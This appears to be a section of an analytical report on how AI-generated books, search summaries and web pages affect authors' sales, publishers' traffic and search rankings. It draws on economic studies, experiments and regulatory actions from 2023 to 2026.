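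The two economists ran Pangram's detector on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of the books and counted any preview not rated fully human as AI. The AI share was close to zero until 2022, reached 30% in 2023 and passed 60% during 2025. If human authors had kept to their 2022 pace and AI had supplied all the growth, a tripling of releases would put the AI share at two-thirds, close to what the detector found. As with Deezer's uploads, AI-made books have therefore added to a fairly steady human supply.

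Amazon does not publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by the number of customers who rated each book, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Within the same category and month, a typical AI book drew 61% fewer ratings than a typical human-written one, which suggests giving an AI book about 0.4 times the weight of a human-written one. The weight could be lower for total readership if a few bestsellers account for much of the readership of human-written books.

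Average readership per book fell as AI books spread, but the top 200 new releases in each category and month stayed about as popular as before. Books below the top 200 were more popular than earlier books at the same rank. With three times as many releases, the 500th most popular book can have more readers than the 500th once did, even if the average book has fewer. AI has therefore added books of middling appeal, without a detectable improvement among the most popular ones.

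Reimers and Waldfogel measure the benefit to readers as *consumer surplus*, the value people get from books beyond what they pay. They estimate that AI books raised it by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another. In the study's first version, from January 2026, they estimated an eventual gain of 25% to 50%, but they had not yet used AI detection to separate AI books from human-written ones.

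The economists collected every release in eight subcategories, including world history and romantic fantasy, and followed authors who had debuted between 2010 and 2022. After adjusting for how output usually changes over a career, they found that these established authors released more books from 2024 onwards. The latest version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, reports that their output of books without AI was stable, so the increase came from books with AI.

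About 10% of established authors' books since 2023 contained AI-generated content, compared with over 40% of newcomers' books. Books with AI content had fewer readers than books without it, mostly because authors whose earlier work had found few readers were the most likely to adopt AI. Among books by the same author, the gap in readership was only 35–40% as large.

The opposite happened on Pixiv, where Kim and colleagues found that illustrators uploaded less and avoided tags common on AI posts. Novelists may be better protected because readers follow an author's name, while people looking for a picture often want a particular character and care less who drew it. Nobody has tested that explanation, and authors could be earning less even if they keep publishing.

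### What novelists earn

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied income using 14,419 novels that Amazon released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published, in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. They ran the AI detector Pangram on the full texts and matched the books to daily sales records. One in five novels had "substantial" AI text, meaning Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the book. These novels made 12.1% of sales in their launch periods, a weight of 0.55. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

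Some AI-made titles sold very well, including one that took $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Authors can also make up for low sales per title by releasing many books. One writer, working as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book.

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied novels with no detected AI text, comparing revenue from the first 90 days after release so that older books had no advantage. Among novels that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text had appeared latest and least. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking income from human authors, and it is evidence against a market-wide decline as the cause.

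But a pattern across eight genres, with one exception, cannot establish the cause. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI was already spreading, and fell only afterwards. If established authors were releasing more books, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, that alone would leave fewer readers for each title. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and evidence of lost sales would help rights holders in copyright cases about AI training.

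The number of novels in the study's sample grew 38-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison is weak evidence about AI's effects, because the sample leaves out everything released before 2023 and so starts almost empty. Even with a constant flow of releases, it would have been 13 times as large by the end, and revenue would have grown more slowly than the number of novels, since most novels sell best soon after they come out.

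### Why the three markets differ

| Market | AI-made share of supply | AI-made share of consumption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | About half of new uploads | 1–3% of streams, largely fraudulent | Up from 0.5% in September 2025 |
| YouTube Shorts, one new account | Unknown | 21% of videos shown | Measured once |
| Self-published genre fiction on Amazon | 20% of titles | 12% of launch sales | About 20% of all sales by mid-2026 |

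Large amounts of AI-made music have been uploaded to Deezer but get little of the listening, while readers of genre fiction are clearly buying AI-made work. Part of the difference is in how the companies treat such work. Deezer labels AI-made albums and does not recommend their tracks. None of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied carried a disclosure about whether it contained AI text, so buyers had little to judge by beyond a short preview.

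People also use music, books and video differently. They play a favourite song hundreds of times, so new music competes with everything they already love. Most people read a romance or a thriller once and then want another like it, so there is steady demand for new titles that follow a familiar pattern. Subscriptions seem to help AI books further. Human-written novels' lead over AI novels in share of sales is 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles are available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. A subscriber who tries an unknown author risks only a little time. Short videos require even less commitment, because viewers don't choose the next clip and can swipe it away in a second.

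AI's share of new titles grew along with its share of fiction sales, so the rise to 20% of sales does not show that the average AI novel now sells as well as a human one. But the gap in readership is narrowing. In the eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel followed, a typical AI book drew about 11% as many ratings as a human-written one in 2023 and about 22% in 2025. The gap also shrank between books by the same author, and authors' growing experience with AI did not explain the change, so the economists attribute it mainly to better models.

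## AI answers in search and the loss of visits to websites

An AI Overview appears on a page the reader has already opened, so it doesn't have to compete for attention as an AI-made novel does in a shop full of other novels.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

When someone enters a query, Google's software first decides whether to show an AI Overview. Google says it shows one when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer. It is more cautious about showing one on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish its exact criteria, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). If the query qualifies, the search system retrieves relevant pages, a version of Google's Gemini model writes a short answer from them, and the software adds links to the sources. Google calls these sources top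 web results, but Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT can search the web, but it can also answer using only what its model learned in training. People have to choose to open a chatbot, while Google's AI Overviews appear by default. Google says more than 2 billion people see them. AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, lets users converse with Gemini and ask follow-up questions, whereas an Overview appears above the usual list of links.

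### How often Overviews appear

Published estimates of how often searches return an AI answer range from 8% to 66% of queries, mainly because researchers tested different kinds of query. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded people's everyday searches. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran prepared lists of queries through Google, and Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending at the time.

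| Study | Queries | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Everyday searches by Americans on desktop computers, early 2026 | 42% (41% in a later revision) |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 representative queries from real users, December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | All 11,500 test queries, including the 5,000 above | 65.6% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending queries, December 2025 | 8.1% |
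| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Questions trigger Overviews far more often than other queries. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 64.7% of questions had one, compared with 9.5% of the rest. Longer searches also trigger them more often. Fortune (2025) reports a study in which Overviews appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those of ten words or more. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews on 94.6% of complex questions from Reddit but 17.4% of product searches from Amazon. Few trending queries trigger Overviews because many concern events that are still unfolding. The rate was 4.8% for topics that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones.

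The 42% figure is the best guide to exposure because it reflects the mix of searches people actually make. It means AI-made text already appears on about two in five results pages, at least for these users.

### An experiment that hid Overviews

Comparing searches with and without Overviews can mislead, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click on anything, whether or not an Overview appears. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by deciding at random who would see Overviews. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from the June 2026 revision of their study, as described by PPC Land.

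The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 qualified and took part. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid every AI Overview for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode. When it hid an Overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

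| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no visit to an outside website | 73% | 54% |

Showing an Overview therefore reduced these clicks by 39.8% and raised zero-click searches by 34.5%. Different habits between the two groups are unlikely to explain this, because they clicked about equally often on searches that did not trigger an Overview, where the extension changed nothing. People who saw Overviews also did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often.

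The loss across all searches is smaller, because most searches had no Overview. People who used Google as normal averaged 0.53 clicks to outside websites per search. Hiding the Overviews would have added about 0.10 clicks per search (0.41 × 0.25), so Overviews removed roughly 16% of the clicks these websites would otherwise have received.

Over 87% of Overviews appeared above all the ordinary results, and nearly all the lost clicks came from those searches. Overviews lower down the page had no measurable effect, but Google chooses where they appear, so those searches may have differed in other ways. The top-ranked website lost the most clicks. According to the April draft, the effect was larger among people over 37 and those comfortable with AI tools.

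Links inside the Overviews did little to compensate. Agarwal and Sen estimate that these links received about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults, reports that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview.

Participants did not seem to miss the Overviews. At the end, both groups gave average scores of about 4 out of 5 for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. But Agarwal acknowledged in an interview with Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember a small gain in convenience when asked about it two weeks later.

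The AI Mode results are less reliable because many people in that group dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed tools that returned Google to a plain list of links. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, about a third fewer than people using Google as normal, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They also rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so average satisfaction across the whole group may be even lower. But the extension sent every search to AI Mode, even when someone only wanted to reach a familiar website. People who choose AI Mode for a particular question may like it much better.

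The participants were desktop users paid to let researchers record their browsing, so the results may not hold for phones or for the wider public. Two weeks is also a short time, but the researchers swapped the two main groups afterwards, while about 60% of participants still had the extension, and Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent. Even a longer experiment of this kind would not show how publishers respond to years of lower traffic, because a few hundred people's clicks cannot change what a newspaper can afford to print.

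### Wikipedia and Reddit

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) ran a much larger test using Wikipedia. Google launched Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until later. So they compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, from December 2023 to December 2024, and did the same with French.

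English articles averaged 4,222 search visits a month before the launch and 3,559 after it, so they kept 84.3% of their earlier traffic. The German versions kept 89.2%. If English traffic would otherwise have followed the German trend, the effect of Overviews is:

0.843 / 0.892 − 1 ≈ −5.5%

The comparison with French gives a loss of 4.8%, or an average of about 100 million visits a month. But German traffic fell about two-thirds as much as English traffic, even though German readers did not yet have Overviews by default. A simple before-and-after comparison of English traffic would have attributed the whole fall to Overviews.

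The estimate depends heavily on the comparison used. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, the figure Xu and colleagues quote. A comparison with Japanese articles still gives 16.5%. The German result would no longer be statistically significant if other causes had pushed the two editions apart after the launch by somewhat more than 40% of their largest shift before the launch. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the researchers' measure of search referrals.

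The experiment's 39.8% loss covers only searches that triggered an Overview, while Wikipedia's 5% loss covers all search visits from all countries, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Americans account for about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic. If Overviews had affected only them, a 5% overall loss would mean their visits fell by about 13%, which is close to the experiment's 16% across all searches. This is only a rough check, since Overviews reached some other countries during 2024 and were less common then.

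Reddit, a site of separate discussion communities, seems to have gained. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares 70,683 ordinary communities, which Overviews can cite, with 34,329 adult ones, which they exclude. After Overviews arrived, average comments per day rose from 105 to 115 in the ordinary communities and fell from 32 to 29 in the adult ones.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit benefits because Overviews cite it often, while it rarely ranked near the top of the ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked high, so it had more to lose. The Reddit study also measured comments, and Reddit could gain people who want to join a discussion while losing visitors who only want an answer. Adult communities are an imperfect comparison group, because anything else that reduced activity there would make Overviews seem more beneficial to the rest of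 Reddit than they were.

### People who switch to chatbots

Chatbots can also replace Google searches. Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht compared the desktop browsing of 2,041 Americans who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard in the tools' first year with that of people who had not yet started. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that search habits hardly changed for about five months. Searches then fell to 21.7% below their earlier average. People asked search engines fewer questions but kept using them to find websites they already knew.

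Adopters' total browsing barely changed, but it moved away from small sites. The researchers ranked websites by traffic and divided them into four groups with equal total traffic. The top group contained seven sites and the bottom one about 4.5 million. Visits to the bottom group fell by 41.8%, while visits to the 500 largest sites did not decline significantly. The adopters were early ones, using chatbots from 2023. They also chose when to start, so a change in their work or interests could explain some of the shift.

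This pattern is bad for the niche writers discussed earlier. They may have little competition from other websites on a rare subject, but a chatbot can answer questions about it too.

### Google's reply

Google says it still sends about as many clicks to websites as it did a year earlier, and that the quality of those clicks has risen. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* explains that Google counts a click as higher quality if the user doesn't immediately return to the search results. By this argument, AI Overviews mostly remove visits that were worth little to the website.

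Agarwal and Sen tested whether the clicks that AI Overviews prevent are worse than other clicks. They measured how often people pressed the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups with and without Overviews. About 40% of the relevant clicks in the group without Overviews would not have happened with them, so if those clicks had been much worse than the rest, they should have pulled down that group's average. Clicks on advertisements in the results did not change, so Google kept those clicks while publishers lost visits.

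The claim about total clicks is harder to check, because Google has published no figures to support it, as Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* notes. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't contradict the experiment. Total clicks can stay level if people search more each year for other reasons, even though websites would have received more clicks without Overviews.

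### Lost visits and lost reporting

Publishers have reported much larger losses than these studies found. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

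Overviews cannot explain all of these declines. They launched in May 2024, after two of the three years covered by Business Insider's figures. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* found that 36 of 50 information sites lost traffic between March 2022 and March 2025, but most of that period also came before Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review cites data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive showing that click-through rates fell by 41% in a year even on searches without an Overview, and nobody has established why. DMG's 89% is the worst case the company reported, and it measures the fall in the chance of a click on a search, which can be much larger than the fall in a site's total traffic.

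The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much Overviews could contribute to a website's loss of visits. If a website gets 40% of its visits from search and loses 16% of those, its total traffic falls by about 6%. If every search that leads to the same website triggers an Overview, it could lose about 16% of its total traffic. Breaking news should lose less traffic, because Google often doesn't show Overviews for it. Recipes, travel guides and health explainers should lose more, and a newspaper that uses income from such pages to pay for reporting could lose reporters even if its news stories keep their readers.

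Some publishers have not seen a fall. Le Monde says its audience has held up since Overviews launched in France (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). But its app traffic and subscriptions have grown, which could hide a loss of visits from search. Small websites have fewer alternatives to search traffic. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after Overviews launched and its traffic fell by 90%.

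The best evidence on newsroom jobs predates Google's AI Overviews. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) tracked newspaper publishers' job advertisements after ChatGPT's release. It found no drop in hiring for editorial and content jobs, and their share of new advertisements rose. However, advertisements do not record layoffs, and the main analysis stops in May 2024. Visits from search were stable until then, but fell after Google launched Overviews that month and changed its ranking algorithm in August. The timing alone cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

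AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, and several publishers that lost search traffic have cut jobs. Nobody has yet measured how many of those jobs would have survived without Overviews.

### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

A publisher can ask AI companies not to copy its web pages by listing their crawlers, the programs that do the copying, in a file on its site called robots.txt. About three-quarters of the top publishers in Zhao and Berman's study did this from mid-2023 to stop AI companies from using their work without paying.

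Blocking AI crawlers seems to have backfired for large publishers. Zhao and Berman compared large publishers that blocked them with those that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. A panel that records only human browsing showed a similar, though less precisely estimated, drop, so the fall was not just due to fewer bot visits. For smaller publishers, the results were too uncertain to show an effect either way.

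Zhao and Berman think the main reason is that chatbots stopped mentioning these publishers, so fewer people thought to visit them. That effect would be surprisingly fast, since chatbots sent publishers very few visitors at the time and blocking does not remove what a model has already learned. Publishers also chose when to block, so if some blocked because they expected to lose readers, blocking would look more harmful than it was.

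Blocking Google-Extended may also make a site less visible in Overviews. Publishers can use this crawler setting to stop Google from training Gemini models on their content or using it as a source for those models. Google says blocking it does not affect search rankings or whether Overviews can use the site. But Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews were significantly less likely than ordinary results to include sites that blocked it, even after accounting for popularity and subject. The study could not show whether blocking caused the difference.

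### How accurately AI relays the news

Errors in AI answers matter more when people read the answers instead of articles. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious problems with sources appeared in 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The companies have since replaced those models, so current error rates may be different.

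In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues split Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. The other 7.0% did not appear in the source text that the researchers could retrieve, though some of these may still be true. Overviews that cited more credible websites were not noticeably more faithful to them, so better sources alone would not solve the problem.

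The 11% is a share of claims and the 45% is a share of answers, so the two are not directly comparable. If each claim independently had a 4.1% chance of conflicting with its source, about a third of answers with ten claims would contain at least one conflict.

The risk of error in AI Overviews is especially high for fast-moving events. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the AI Overview gave Paul as the winner. Only one of the cited sources contained that claim, a post from a satirical sports account.

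### How many people get news from chatbots

Relatively few people regularly get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports an international survey in which 10% of respondents used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Use was highest among the youngest adults, at 17%, and among people who already follow the news closely. The most common use was asking follow-up questions about a story, so a chatbot can add to someone's reading as well as replace it.

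Across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of that gap exists because only 9% used chatbots for news, which means over 40% of chatbot news users said they always or often clicked through. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% of visits on which people clicked a source in an AI Overview. Chatbot users may be more curious, but people also tend to overstate how often they check sources.

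These figures leave out people who read AI Overviews when they search for news. Overviews probably reach many more people than chatbots do, even though Google restricts them for searches about the latest stories.

### Orders and investigations

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Until then, publishers who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews also risked losing their place in the ordinary results. The order bars Google from ranking a site lower in those results for opting out. It also requires Google to credit publishers with clear links and give them data on how people engage with their content in AI features.

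Most of these duties were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. A separate order, due to take effect on 17 December, requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google plans to test the new controls in the UK before offering them worldwide.

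Letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews may not bring back their readers. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can often write the same Overview from another newspaper's account of the same facts, and the reader still has little reason to click. Agarwal and Sen make a similar point and suggest that regulators also consider how prominent Overviews and their links are. Opting out should work better for publishers with information that nobody else has.

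The order does not make Google pay for content. In January, before imposing the order, the regulator said it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on payment terms, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). Google has begun testing payments to some publishers for content used in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Experiment Pays Publishers For AI Overview Content* (2026).

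The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google broke competition law by using publishers' work and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment or a workable way to refuse. It was still considering the case in mid-2026. In the United States, Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Abu-Fadel reports that publishers' legal challenges had stalled in court by October 2026.

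## How search engines and platforms rank, pay for and remove AI-made content

However much AI-made content gets published, search engines and platforms could keep it marginal by ranking it lower, refusing to pay for it or removing it.

Ranking an item lower is a mild penalty, so a platform can apply it on weak evidence, such as a sudden jump in how much a site publishes. But publishers can withstand it if their articles are very cheap to produce. In the earlier example, where an article breaks even at 20 visits, a publisher can fall from 200 visits per article to 20 without losing money. Publishers respond to the penalty by publishing more or by taking over a site that already ranks well.

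Refusing to pay for an item removes its income however many people see it, but this works only on platforms that pay producers themselves, as YouTube and Spotify do. The platform also has to detect what it won't pay for, such as near-identical videos or plays by bots. Producers respond by varying their videos slightly more or spreading the bots' plays across more songs.

Removal is the harshest penalty, and mistakes hurt human producers most. At the false-alarm rate Deezer reports for its detector, a service that received 90,000 human-made tracks a day and deleted everything flagged would wrongly delete up to nine a day. At 1%, it would delete 900. Someone whose AI-made tracks are deleted can upload new ones under another name at almost no cost.

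Many platforms look for signs of spam, such as copied text, bulk publishing or fake plays, rather than judging items by who made them. This avoids penalizing people who use AI carefully, but it also lets through any AI-made item that audiences seem to like.

### AI-made articles in Google's results

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. The researchers kept the English articles and listicles and ran them through an AI detector from the company Surfer. The detector classed 14% of them as AI-made, but only 7% of the articles in first place. In Graphite's own tests, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-made ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

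About half of new articles were AI-made at the time. With a supply share of 50% and an exposure share of 14%, the relative exposure weight is:

*w* = (0.14 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.86) ≈ 0.16

By this estimate, an AI-made article turns up in search results about a sixth as often as a human-made one. But the 50% is a share of newly published articles that Graphite drew from Common Crawl, while the 14% is a share of all articles that rank for the chosen search terms, many of which could be older than ChatGPT. If AI-made articles were a quarter of all existing articles, for example, one would turn up about half as often as a human-made article. But people click most on the top results, where AI-made articles are rarest, so their share of clicks is probably below 14%.

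For search terms that returned both AI-made and human-written pages, the researchers compared one of each, chosen at random from the same results, which avoids mismatched samples. The human-written pages ranked significantly higher. AI-made articles may be worse or appear on newer sites with fewer links, so this does not show that Google's software recognises AI text.

Graphite's earlier study, *AI Content & Search* (May 2024), used a different detector on the top 20 results for 2,200 search terms. It reports that 12% of the pages were more than half AI-made, including 3% that were almost entirely so. The researchers first discarded about 40% of the pages because the detector's results for them were uncertain, which may have removed many pages of mixed authorship. The highest-ranked human-written page was in the top five half of the time, while the highest-ranked AI-made page was on the second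 page of results half of the time. But there were many more human-written pages, so the highest-ranked of them would come out ahead even if Google ranked pages at random.

Graphite sells advice on how to get noticed in search to clients such as Adobe and Upwork, so it has a commercial interest in finding that cheap machine-written pages do badly. The newer of the two studies is also 18 months old, and AI models write better now.

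### Google's spam rule and the Discover feed

Google allows AI-made pages, but its rule against "scaled content abuse" forbids mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. In January 2024 Google told 404 Media that it did not focus on whether an AI or a human had written a news article. In its guidance, Google now tells sites to fact-check AI-made content by hand before publishing, including titles and image descriptions (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*). A Google spam update in August 2026 seems to have targeted mass-produced AI text (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*).

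AI-made stories have still reached many readers through Google Discover, which recommends stories without a search query, so a new page with a striking headline can spread quickly. By December 2025, the French news site Next (2025) had identified about 8,900 sites as wholly or partly AI-made, and 251 of them had at some point been among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. That is under 3% of the sites, but they cost so little to run that this may be enough to make them worthwhile.

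Some operators get in by buying web addresses that previous owners let expire, according to a specialist quoted by the trade publication Press Gazette. Others don't need advertising income, so refusing to pay for their stories would not stop them. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes one such fraud, called Pushpaganda, which used AI-made stories in Discover to trick people into accepting browser notifications and then sent them false security warnings.

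In October 2025 Google told Press Gazette that its systems kept the "vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. A month later the company said it was "actively working on a fix", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Working On Fixing Google Discover AI Spam Problem* (2025).

A year after that statement, Google removed nine large AI-made sites from Discover in France. Together they had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed there, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by Next. Three of the sites belonged to the magazine publisher Reworld Media. A subcontractor of two established newspapers, Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, ran four others on the newspapers' web addresses. In an email to one publisher, Google cited mass-produced content and cloaking, which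 means showing Google's crawler a different page from the one readers see. The penalties were manual, so staff had to decide each case individually.

Google Discover now uses signals that Google developed to find AI "slop" in search, and it automatically filters out low-quality pages before ranking the rest, according to *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026). The report appeared on 4 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured the effect.

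### Do ranking systems prefer AI-written text?

Some research suggests that ranking software can favour AI-written text even if nobody intends it to. Many search systems use a *neural retriever*, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how closely their numbers match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with much the same meaning, an effect known as *source bias*.

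Newer tests suggest that the bias comes from how developers train these systems. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which human-written passages had AI-written counterparts. Five had learned mainly from queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. These five favoured AI text in almost every collection, while the other eight gave mixed results.

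To measure the size of the bias, the researchers calculated each kind of text's share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher positions. On MS MARCO, a widely used collection of real search queries, AI passages took 51% to 56% under the five biased retrievers. On a collection about COVID-19, they took 57% to 67%.

Huang and colleagues also took three retrievers that had not learned from marked examples and trained them on MS MARCO. All three shifted towards AI text, probably because passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest, as does AI text, so a retriever can learn to use fluency as a shortcut for judging relevance. But the direct link between predictability and ranking scores was very weak, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.03, so other features of the text must matter too. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward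 LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, independently found the same effect of training on MS MARCO.

If training causes the bias, developers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so both by choosing training examples that differed less in style and by removing the part of the numerical representation that reflected the bias.

Language models may also prefer AI-written text. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The models picked the AI-written version more often than human readers did. But *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents and found that an apparent preference for AI-rewritten documents came from how much of the original content each version kept.

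In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the Korean search company Naver, tested how search rankings change as AI-made pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 queries, they collected ten real web pages from Google and added AI-written articles one at a time. When half of the pages were AI-made, those pages took 68% of the top ten places under traditional keyword matching and 76% when a language model ranked the results. These shares correspond to exposure weights of about 2.1 and 3.2, compared with the 0.16 estimated for Google.

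The experiment favoured AI-made pages. A model wrote them by combining pages that Google already ranked highly, following instructions to write like a search marketing specialist and include important keywords. The ranking methods used only the text, while a real search engine also considers links and a site's reputation. That could explain much of the difference from Google's results, and it suggests that AI-made pages rank poorly in practice because of where people publish them as well as how they read.

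A model's answers based on these results were about as accurate as before, at 68–71%, so a company tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the change in sources. In a second test, the researchers used AI articles with deliberate factual errors. When these articles made up half of the pages, keyword matching still gave them 24% of the top ten results, but the language model kept almost all of them out. A platform that can afford to have a model check every result may therefore be able to filter out bad AI-made pages while still favouring good ones.

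### AI answers that cite AI-made pages

AI search tools also have to choose sources, and estimates of how many of those sources are AI-made vary widely.

| Study | Questions | AI-made share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite, 2025 | 1,000 questions based on search terms | ChatGPT 18%, Perplexity 18% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026 | 712 questions on politics, health and the environment | Copilot 27.8%, Gemini 14.7%, Perplexity 9.4%, ChatGPT 7.3% |
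| Graphite, June 2026 | About 1,000 questions, mostly asking for the best of something | ChatGPT 42.7% |

The middle row comes from *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), which used Pangram's detector and put the overall share at about 16%. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because Pangram missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-made. The ChatGPT figure is probably also too low because it is 765 AI-made pages out of all 10,453 that ChatGPT cited, but the researchers could download only about three-quarters of the pages in the study. If the missing pages resembled the rest, ChatGPT's share would be about 10%.

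The last row comes from Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*. Most of its questions ask for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies publish many AI-made pages to influence the answers. Questions about health or politics more often lead to government sites. Graphite also used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-made. On more general questions, closer to those in Graphite's 2025 study, the share was 20.6% in January 2026 and 27.5% in June. Graphite used the same method in both months, so these figures are better evidence of growth than a comparison between studies.

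Chatbots that cite AI-written articles could create a feedback loop. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the best video games and publish the answer as an article. If the chatbot later uses that article as a source, its next answers could become more like the first one. As more people do this, the answers might converge even if human opinion stays as varied as before.

Graphite simulated this loop 1,528 times with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of real web pages. It then rewrote one or more answers as articles, which Graphite added to the sources or used to replace original pages before the next round. Graphite counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things or, if the question did not ask for a list, said essentially the same thing. By the end, 79.6% had collapsed. For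 a question about the best Twitch streamers, one name went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while another that had been common disappeared.

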